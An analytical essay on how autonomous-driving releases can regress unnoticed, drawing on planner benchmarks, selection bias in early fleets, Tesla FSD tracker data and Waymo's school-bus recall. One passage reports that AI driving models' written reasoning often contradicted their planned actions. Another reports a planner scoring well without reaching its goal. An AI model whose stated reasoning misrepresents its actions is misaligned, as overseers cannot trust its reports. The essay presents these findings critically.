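A model can do well in a closed-loop test and still fail in situations that the test leaves out. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, created a benchmark called interPlan by altering 80 scenes from nuPlan. In some scenes they added parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles or pedestrians stepping into the road, and in others they changed the destination so that the car had to change lanes. They tested eight planners without further training. The average score was 69 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 22 on interPlan.

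| Planner | Ordinary scenes | interPlan | Jaywalkers only | Accident sites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | 48 | 0 |
| IDM | 77 | 31 | 66 | 0 |
| GameFormer | 75 | 11 | 48 | 0 |
| DTPP | 73 | 25 | 44 | 18 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 25 | 56 | 0 |

The order of the planners changed much less than their scores. Across all eight, the rank correlation between ordinary scenes and interPlan is about 0.82, so the ordinary test ranked the planners fairly well. But it was a very poor guide to whether any of them could get past an accident, since seven of the eight scored zero in the accident scenes.

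The order did change within some categories. IDM follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. PDM-Closed builds on IDM by simulating several possible paths and picking the best. PDM-Closed beat IDM on ordinary scenes and on interPlan as a whole, but did worse with jaywalkers, though there were only ten such scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues trace this to PDM-Closed looking only two seconds ahead. In two of the jaywalker scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

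interPlan's scoring has its own gaps. PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenes without once reaching the lane it was supposed to enter, because it earned points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one.

By 2026, planners could do much better on these scenes. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed so that it could change lanes, search for a new path at every step and briefly relax traffic rules when something blocked the way. The extended planner, RAD, scored 72. LAD, a learned planner built on a language model, scored 40, and a combination of the two scored 74.

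Ghosh and colleagues argue that many supposedly hard scenes required only the ability to change lanes. This suggests that the failures of 2024 came more from a few missing skills than from a general inability to handle rare situations. It also means that developers can often fix a category of failure once a test includes it. RAD's result is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has listed, because its developers knew which kinds of scene interPlan contained.

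### A thousand unusual scenes

Wagner and colleagues recorded real scenes instead of altering ordinary ones. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 scenarios collected over two years, including roadworks, accidents, closed roads, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The test is open-loop and uses their ten-point score.

The highest average was 5.06, from Alpamayo 2, a relative of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. UniAD, a well-known model from 2023, averaged 3.29. The expert's own driving scored only 5.93 when the researchers reduced it to simple steering and speed commands and replayed those, so 5.06 should not be read as a failure in half the scenes. The median score was 3.5 for both models, which suggests that Alpamayo 2 was much better in some scenes and little better in many others.

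Alpamayo 2 also writes out its reasoning before it plans, but Wagner and colleagues found that reading such reasoning doesn't work well as a way to check a release. Across ten models that produce written explanations, the actions in the explanation differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes, and in 86% for Alpamayo 2. For example, a model could write that it will stop for a road worker and then plan to drive on. In eight of the ten models, carrying out the written actions would have improved the average score.

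### Mostly simulation against simulation

Almost all of these experiments compare one artificial test with another. Codevilla and colleagues used some real videos, and NAVSIM and KITScenes LongTail use real recordings, but no model drove the car in any of them. Only Aich and colleagues compared test scores with physical driving, and they used vehicles small enough to be safe around pedestrians. A high correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores is evidence that a test that needs little compute can stand in for a simulation that needs much more, but it doesn't measure how well that simulation predicts collisions on real roads.

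Most of the studies also compare different models at one point in time. A company would learn more from a long series of its own releases, by comparing each release's test scores before launch with its failures on the road afterwards in each scenario category. The two versions of DiffusionDrive cover only one step in such a series, and neither is a commercial product.

Even a perfect correlation between total scores wouldn't rule out a regression in a rare category, because both tests could leave that category out.

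## Why the first cars to receive a release can mislead

A trial in customers' cars takes place on real roads among real people, so it avoids errors in how a simulator shows signs or predicts lorry drivers' reactions. But the first cars to receive a release are still a sample, and companies rarely choose them at random.

In the running example, rare situations make up 2% of the public's miles. Suppose they make up only 1% of the early fleet's miles. In those cars, the old release would fail 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9 times per million miles, and the new one 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 250 = 10.42 times. The company would see a 4% improvement. Once everyone has the release, the overall failure rate would be 9% higher than before, at 12.84 per million miles instead of 11.80.

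The company may also compare the early fleet's failure rate with the old release's rate among all customers. That comparison shows a 12% fall, from 11.80 to 10.42, partly because the early fleet's driving is easier. After the wide rollout, the failure rate of the same software rises by 23%, from 10.42 to 12.84. People who follow the figures may blame a later update for a change that came from the mix of driving.

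### Which way each difference pushes the result

Companies tend to start in places where they expect the software to do well, and they may train it for those streets. Reuters (2026) interviewed former Tesla employees, who said staff spent months filming the small area of Austin where the company's robotaxis would start in June 2025. Workers then labelled the footage to prepare the software for particular streets and manoeuvres. Results from such an area will probably look better than those from a city without that preparation.

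The time of year can bias the results in either direction. A two-week trial in July includes no snow and very few school buses, while a trial during a January storm can make a release look worse than it will in spring.

The first cars to receive a release often have the newest hardware, which usually improves their driving. Tesla's v13, for example, ran only on cars with its newer HW4 computer (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*). If owners of older cars later receive a version cut down to fit a slower computer, the early results will overstate how well their cars will drive.

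Drivers also choose when to switch supervised software on. Someone who has seen it struggle at roadworks may take over before the next site, and the data then won't show a regression in how it handles a road worker's stop sign. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the miles that remain "easy miles". He cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive the dangerous stretch.

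Careful drivers can make a new release look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the company counts crashes or takeovers. Suppose the old release makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles. Drivers who catch 99% of them would have one crash, and drivers who catch 97% would have three. If a new release makes twice as many mistakes but goes to the more careful group, they would have two crashes per million miles, so it would look safer than the old release in the less careful group. But careful drivers also brake sooner when they are unsure, so the new release may look worse if the company counts takeovers.

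Demanding testers can make a good release look bad. Some volunteers seek out difficult junctions and film the results. In the milder version of the running example, failures in rare situations rise from 100 to 150 per million miles, but the overall failure rate on the road falls by 8%. If rare situations made up 5% of the testers' miles, their failure rate would rise from 14.5 to 15.1 per million miles. The company might then hold back a release that would have reduced total failures.

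### Ten early trials and 101 later ones

Economists have measured this kind of bias with much better data than anyone has published on driving releases. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied Opower, an American company that mails households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Electricity companies had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Because recipients were chosen at random, each trial gave a sound estimate of the reports' effect on its own population.

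In the first ten trials, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households involved, such as their heating, house size and usual consumption, to predict the average effect in the next 101 trials. He tried two methods, which predicted savings of about 1.67% and 1.92%. The actual average was 1.26%, so the first prediction was too high by roughly a third and the second by roughly half.

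Adjusting for known differences made one prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the first ten trials, and the later trials included more of these homes, so the adjustment raised the forecast, but the later effects were smaller.

Several things favoured the early sites. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Many utilities also sent the reports first to heavy electricity users, who could save more. For-profit utilities mostly joined later, and the reports worked less well among their customers. Even so, the utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in the reports' effect from earlier to later sites.

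Most of the selection between utilities was unintentional. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 of them to get the first ten, and had little idea where the reports would work best. A car company could likewise end up with an unusually favourable early fleet unintentionally. In Opower's case, adding more self-selected sites improved predictions only slowly, while a fairly small random sample of sites gave much better predictions.

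Allcott also describes a medical case with stakes closer to those of driving. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found that the operation worked fairly well, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

Early driving results could also understate how well a release works. Allcott notes that this kind of bias can arise if, for example, the organisations most willing to try something new already run similar programmes and have less left to gain. His results show that a large early sample can give a precise estimate for the wrong population, even when every trial in it is well run.

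### A fault that the first cars caught within a day

Early fleets can also reveal faults that a company's own tests miss. In October 2021, Tesla was preparing to release FSD Beta 10.3 to selected owners. According to Torque News' *Elon Musk Confirms Tesla Is Rolling Back FSD Beta 10.3*, the group had started with about 2,000 early-access testers. Tesla had then added about 1,000 owners with a perfect Safety Score, its rating of how carefully someone drives, and was extending access to owners with a score of 99.

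Teixeira and Jin reported for Reuters that Tesla had announced that it would release 10.3 on Friday, 22 October. On Saturday, Musk wrote that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights and that a fix was under way. Tesla sent out the release late that night.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes what happened next. On Sunday morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warning and braking features, restored earlier software, or did both. By the evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning.

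The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla received 39 customer reports, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault could appear when a car came out of Sentry Mode, in which a parked car monitors its surroundings, or Summon Standby Mode. One of the car's two chips had been in a low-power state, and the new software could fail to properly restore communication between the two. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated a false speed for another vehicle, which set off the warnings and the brakes. The filing describes only this communication fault, although Torque News blamed the rollback on cars reversing in the middle of left turns.

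Musk said it was impossible to test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. The early fleet exposed this problem because the trigger was common and nobody could overlook a chime and a sudden stop. The regression at the worker's sign would have been much harder to notice. If each of the 11,728 cars had driven 20 miles that Sunday and met such a sign once every 5,000 miles, the fleet would have encountered about 47 signs. The new release would have missed about one of them, and an attentive driver would probably have braked.

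If Tesla had applied its Safety Score threshold without exception, the fault would have kept some of the drivers who encountered it out of the next trial. Collision warnings lower an owner's score, and Torque News reported that some scores had fallen below 99 during drives on 10.3. Those owners did not know whether Tesla would let them back into the programme.

### From 9,263 miles to 1,642

Tesla doesn't publish takeover rates for each release, so outsiders rely on volunteers. On the FSD Community Tracker, run by the early tester Elias Martinez, drivers record problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later. Critical disengagements on the site include those that avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Hetzner (2025) reports in *'Elon is gambling'* that the site recognises its top contributors every week.

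Early figures on the tracker have been unreliable before. In January 2025, Musk celebrated v13's 724 highway miles per critical disengagement as "exponential improvement". According to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*, the tracker had only about 8,000 miles of v13 data at the time. When it had nearly twice as many, the highway figure had fallen to 624.

In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported a first figure for v14 of 732 miles per critical disengagement. That was based on just over 4,000 miles of driving, or five or six critical disengagements. The figure for v14.1, which only early-access users had, later reached 9,263 miles. Tesla then sent v14.2 to about 1.5 million cars with a 30-day free trial, and the figure for that version was 1,642 miles.

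Benzinga reported that Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, saw a collapse in safety. In 2026, Dominik Roth published a personal analysis of the tracker's data that reached a much more favourable conclusion. These are the figures behind his charts:

| | v13.2 | v14.1 | v14.2 | v14.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | 444 | 9,263 | 1,642 | 1,750 |
| Miles per critical disengagement, city | 217 | 4,109 | 696 | 853 |
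| Drives with a critical disengagement | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Drives with any disengagement | 19.8% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 35.5% |

Roth calls the peak "9,300 city miles", but his code shows that 9,263 is the figure for all roads and 4,109 is the figure for cities. Johnson also gave 4,109 city miles for the peak, and 809 after v14.2 came out. Roth's estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 miles for the later versions covers all roads too, so both figures in his comparison use the same measure despite the wrong label. From v14.1 to v14.2, the figure fell by more than 80%, both for all roads and for cities.

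Roth argues that this fall is mostly an artefact, partly because the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moved", going from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share of drives with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, more than fivefold, which matches the fall in miles. The share without one looks stable only because nearly all drives go well.

He then tests three explanations. The first is that inexperienced trial users took over more often and lowered the average. When he excludes testers with under 50 miles, the share of drives without a critical disengagement changes by no more than half a percentage point in any version. It doesn't change at all for v14.2 or v14.3, which is fairly good evidence that beginners on the tracker did not cause the low later figures.

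For v14.1, however, excluding the beginners lowers the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%. The peak of 9,263 miles appears to come from the filtered data. The table implies about 18 miles per drive, so if the tracker counted all testers, the peak would be only about 3,000 miles and most of the fall would disappear.

The filter also screens only for inexperience. Someone who has driven thousands of miles with FSD may still live in a harder city than the first testers, drive in worse weather or use the system on more difficult trips. Roth's figures by state range from 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas to 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Some of that range is surely chance, but if the Texas and California figures were right, a group that went from driving only in Texas to driving half its miles in California would see its average fall from 2,524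 miles to about 607 with no change in the software.

The second explanation is a real regression. Among the 387 testers in the dataset, Roth found 17 with usable data on both v13 and v14. Their average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points, and he counts 12 of the 17 as improved or steady. Following the same people removes many of the differences between early and later users.

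But this comparison is between v13 and v14 as a whole, so it can't show whether the apparent collapse from v14.1 to v14.2 was real. The 17 testers also include only people who had at least one critical disengagement on both versions, because the tracker's data didn't give a usable rate for anyone else. Roth points out that this excludes people who stopped having them on v14. It also excludes people who had none on v13 and then started having them, so it could hide regressions as well as improvements. And if each tester's rate were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least 12 of the 17 would still improve about 7% of the time.

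The third explanation, which Roth considers confirmed, is that v14.1 had too little data. He says the peak came from a handful of early drives and had an extremely wide confidence interval. But his code plots a narrow interval, from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which cannot be right if there were only a few critical disengagements.

How well a small sample explains the peak depends on how many critical disengagements were behind it, which Roth doesn't say. If there was one in 9,263 miles, software as unreliable as v14.2 would do that well about 2% of the time. That is unlikely but not absurd for a figure that drew attention because it was so high. Five in about 46,000 miles would practically rule out chance. Electrek's October figure implies five or six, which makes the small-sample explanation harder to accept unless the tracker later filtered most of them out.

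The peak was most likely too high, because it depended so much on which volunteers were included. The data don't show whether v14.2 was also somewhat worse than v14.1. Both did much better than v13 on the tracker, although Roth's estimate of a five- to eightfold gain is larger than the roughly fourfold gain in his table for v14.2 and v14.3.

Roth does find one probable regression, in a build called v14.3.2. The share of drives with any disengagement more than doubled between v14.2 and v14.3, and he traces the increase to that build. Users complained of navigation errors and phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no reason. He blames a rewrite of the compiler, the program that translates the driving model into instructions for the car's chip, but he doesn't test whether it was the cause. The build also introduced a more structured way to log the reasons for takeovers, which may have led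 people to record more takeovers. The improvement he sees in v14.3.3 counts against the logging explanation if the new logging remained in place.

Critical disengagements did not increase with v14.3, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed the one fault for which Roth has good evidence. The much larger fall from v14.1 to v14.2 may have been largely due to a change in the sample.

### Tesla's own comparisons

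Tesla has far more data than the tracker, but its published comparisons have a similar weakness. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla separates collision rates by type of road and by year. It says it cannot currently separate them across the whole fleet by traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It acknowledges that these factors may affect when drivers turn FSD on, and describes its results as associations rather than estimates of FSD's effect.

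Separating local roads from highways helps, but some miles on each type of road are more difficult than others. Suppose a tenth of the miles on local roads are difficult and have ten times as many collisions per mile as the rest. If drivers use FSD on all the easy miles but only half of the difficult ones, difficult miles make up about 5% of FSD's driving on local roads. Its collision rate would then be 22% below the local-road average even if it drove exactly as well as people do.

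Tesla records the weather and time of day in its fixed-route tests in Europe, which solves part of the sampling bias problem. But Tesla says these tests can't replace data from the whole fleet.

Drivers can be very selective about using FSD. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion FSD miles that Tesla reported in November 2025 by about 2.9 million equipped cars in the United States and got only about 2,200 miles per car over its lifetime. Many owners may never have used FSD, and those who do may differ from the rest in age, income and where they live. He concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

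In May 2026, Reuters examined Tesla's safety claims with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers. Tesla executives had said that cars using its driver-assistance software were ten times safer than human drivers. The company got that figure by comparing Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often much less severe. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used airbag crashes for both groups, the ratio fell to about three.

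Benedetti told Reuters that even that figure does not mean FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Tesla also counts crashes only up to five seconds after FSD switches off, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Research shows that people often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic. Ten of the researchers called Tesla's report misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, and in June Markey (2026) raised the findings in a letter from the US Senate to NHTSA.

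Some of these errors matter less in a comparison between two releases. If Tesla counts airbag crashes for both, the mismatch with towed vehicles disappears, and if the same owners receive both, the cars will be similar in age. The bias from drivers choosing when to use FSD is harder to remove. If v14 makes drivers confident enough to leave FSD on in heavy city traffic, its record may look worse than v13's for that reason alone.

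Two of the former employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. In the Utah office where many of them labelled video, screens displayed the miles between interventions. One former employee said the number went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. The employees' accounts of particular behaviours are better evidence of regressions than that number. But they saw only the clips managers assigned to them, so they could not tell how common each problem was on the road.

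## Waymo's August 2025 release and stopped school buses

The former Tesla employees knew of regressions only from the clips they were assigned, but Waymo documented one of its own in a recall filing, where it identified the release and explained the cause.

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is extended. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 caused some cars to drive on too early after stopping or slowing for such a bus.

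### An old feature and a new prediction method

Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. At a stopped school bus, the old feature and the new predictions could combine like this:

1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
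2. The software predicts what the bus and the other traffic will do next.
3. Based on those predictions, it calculates that the car may be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature puts clearing the way ahead of waiting, so the car drives on.
5. The car passes the bus while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

Waymo didn't give an example of a prediction that caused this. Perhaps the software expected the bus to pull out. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus won't pull out until the driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to move before then.

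Waymo said that the feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. Testing the feature alone might have revealed nothing, because it wasn't new, and testing the predictions alone could have shown an improvement. A tester could find the fault only by running both in the same car at a stopped bus and continuing to watch after the car slowed down.

The fix made staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo didn't say whether the fix also changed the predictions.

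### Eight weeks from the first known event to the last fix

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's field monitoring detected this, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of the fault. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, and found the cause.

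On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November. It also said that the fault had caused no collisions.

On the same day as Waymo's first known case, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street blocked by a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA cited a media report when it opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

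The Atlanta event may not be the one in Waymo's filing. Waymo's description mentions a car slowing to 5 mph, but not one driving around the front of a bus. Waymo also explained the Atlanta event differently, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. It said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

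Koopman says Waymo reacted only once there was public pressure. The filing gives Waymo some support, since the company's monitoring recorded an event on 22 September and its engineers were investigating in October. But the filing doesn't give the date in October when they began. When the committee chose the hotfix, NHTSA had been investigating for 13 days, and Austin's school district had written to Waymo the day before to demand action.

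On 24 November, before Waymo had announced a recall, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it planned to file one for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one on 2 December, and the company did so on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

### What the bus cameras sampled

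The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A program flags possible violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and district police decide which ones to cite. The district had been mailing tickets to Waymo but recognised the pattern only after the Atlanta report prompted it to review its footage. An assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo cars.

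These cameras sample the situation in which the August release had got worse. That situation has little effect on averages over all driving. Waymo has said its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If there were 5,000 a week and each lasted a tenth of a mile, they would make up 500 of the roughly 2 million miles the fleet was driving each week in October 2025, or 0.025%.

Crash statistics would not have shown the regression, because it caused no crashes. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. If that is right, even a good simulation might have predicted few additional collisions from this release.

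The cameras also produce a biased sample. They record cars that pass illegally, so the district can count violations but not the times a Waymo car waited properly. They also make Austin look worse than places without cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on someone witnessing a violation.

### 19 violations and 12 citations

Austin's count is often treated as a count of failures caused by the August release, but it covers a longer period and more kinds of behaviour:

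| Period | Violations in Austin | Software in Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to late October | 12 | August release in broad use only from mid-September |
| Late October to 14 November | 7 | August release, with the hotfix arriving from 5 November |
| 18 November to 12 January | 5 | Hotfix in every affected car |

The first two rows add up to the 19 violations the district listed on 20 November. These occurred between the first day of school and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That period began about four weeks before the broad deployment, so a few of the violations could have involved older software. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault across all its cities, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not among them.

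Some of those incidents probably had another cause. In videos described by NewsNation, some cars didn't stop for the bus at all, or passed its first stop arm and then halted abruptly beside it. Others stopped briefly and then drove around it, which fits Waymo's explanation. Koopman says many of the incidents don't fit, because the cars never visibly slowed. Waymo's description includes cars that were still "stopping", so it can cover a car that only slowed, but not easily one that never reacted to the bus.

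Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had said that software updates were in place. In one, a car waited for a student to cross in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road. This closely matches the fault. But all five happened while Waymo was still rolling out the hotfix to its fleet, so those cars may not have had it yet. The incidents show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, but they don't show that the hotfix failed.

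### Violations after the fix

The five incidents in the last row are harder for Waymo to explain. The first happened on 1 December. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, the district's police chief said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports three more on 11, 13 and 19 December and another on 12 January 2026, which brought the total to 24.

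Waymo and the district had tried to find the problem together. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update, but Austin's numbers are too small to confirm or refute that. The district had been averaging 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, there would have been about eight in the roughly five and a half weeks of classes after the fix, allowing for holidays. There were five, and if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in six.

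According to the filing, the remedy for the December recall was the November hotfix. The later violations therefore came after one failed fix, though Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two.

Investigators have published a detailed account of only one of these later events. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations, opened an inquiry on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

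On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus coming the other way on an undivided road. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four before the Waymo car and one after it, and nobody crashed.

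In this event the software stopped the car, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The August fault doesn't explain that person's mistake, although the car still needed help to recognise signals flashing in clear daylight. A count of illegal passes would group this event with the earlier ones, even though they need different remedies.

The NTSB also listed a violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin events. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the inquiry opened that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

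In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine the hotfix, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's incident total is confidential. If the total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 incidents must have followed the fix, far more than the five that Austin had made public by mid-January.

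The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. Suppose NHTSA counted 30 incidents in the nine weeks before the hotfix was complete and 31 in the roughly 16 weeks of classes from then to the end of March. The weekly rate would have fallen by about 40%. But NHTSA had asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If the earlier count covers all three years, a majority after the fix would look much worse for Waymo.

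### An old fault or a new one?

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks why Waymo either didn't know or didn't act if its cars had been passing school buses all along, and how the behaviour got through validation if it was new in autumn 2025. The second possibility also weakens the argument that Waymo's driving experience shows its cars are safe. Waymo had reached 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, but those miles came from earlier software and didn't predict how the August release would behave around school buses.

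Waymo's filing supports the second possibility for the fault in the recall. The behaviour appeared only with the August release, and engineers identified it in October. The older feature had a weakness, but it had caused no known trouble until the predictions changed, so the fault is still a regression.

The filing leaves the matter open for the other events. Waymo's engineers were investigating an *increased* rate of passes, which suggests that the earlier rate was not zero. NHTSA wrote in October 2025 that earlier incidents like the one in Atlanta were very likely, given its discussions with Waymo and the miles the fleet had driven. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts three months before the release. Both halves of Koopman's dilemma may therefore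 be true, with an older problem in detecting buses or their signals alongside the new one.

Koopman also speculates that the trouble came from a major switch to end-to-end machine learning. In its explanation, Waymo describes two functions that interacted badly, which can happen in any large software system, and doesn't mention such a switch.

### Better than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), a spokesperson also cited Waymo's wider record of five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and twelve times fewer involving pedestrians.

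Those crash figures may be right, but they average over all of Waymo's driving, so they are of little use for judging how its cars behave around school buses. They also compare Waymo with human drivers rather than comparing the August release with the previous one.

Koopman estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. He divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by its roughly 200 cars there, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars. For everyone else, he divides more than 7,000 violations by the number of cars in an area of about 700,000 people with two cars per household, which gives about 1 per 100. He also notes that about 98% of the people Austin cited did not receive a second citation that semester, while violations by Waymo's cars continued.

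The cameras record both groups in the same way, which makes this a better comparison than one based on crashes. But Koopman counts violations per car, and a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 vehicles and 2 million miles a week imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, while a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230. If encounters with school buses rise in proportion to mileage, Koopman's tenfold gap shrinks to a little over twofold. The gap is larger than that if robotaxis do a greater share of their driving at night than private cars do, because no school buses are running then.

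Waymo cars committed about 0.34% of the violations at Austin's stopped school buses, so they did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.34% of the traffic there. Waymo can count how often its cars encountered stopped buses, and its Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before the recall, but the company has published neither the count nor the rates. Until it does, neither its claim nor Koopman's estimate is well supported.

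The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. If its cars crash less than the human drivers who would replace them, a pause could cause more injuries overall. Koopman rejects such trade-offs and wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation.

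### Results that Waymo hasn't published

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for much of the missing information, including the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version involved in every incident, and all related tests and simulations, with the measures Waymo used to judge them. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January 2026 and are not public.

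Without them, the only well-established claim of the three about a worse release is that the August release did worse in a particular category. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the true overall rate of failures rose or fell. The new prediction method may have prevented crashes in other situations, and Waymo presumably expected some benefit from it, but the company hasn't published a comparison with the previous release.

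It is also very likely that testing missed the loss, since engineers traced the fault only after cars had begun passing buses on the road. Why testing missed it is unknown. Waymo tracks compliance with some traffic rules per encounter before a release, but it hasn't said whether stopping for school buses was one of them, or whether its simulator included buses that stayed stopped long enough for the fault to appear.

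The timing of the release may be another explanation. It is dated 20 August, one day after Austin's schools reopened, so much of the road testing before it may have taken place in the summer, when few school buses were running. No source confirms this, and simulations can include school buses at any time of year. Schools were also open during the roughly four weeks between the release date and the broad deployment. If the first cars to receive the release were driving near schools in those weeks, the fault could have appeared then, unless there were too few cars to meet many buses.

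## Tests and rollouts that can detect the loss

Waymo might have found its school-bus fault before launch by testing the August release and its predecessor with the same stopped buses and watching both for a full minute. Running two releases through identical scenes is one of the cheapest ways to look for a regression and puts nobody at risk, but it only covers situations that somebody thought to include.

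### The same scenes for both releases

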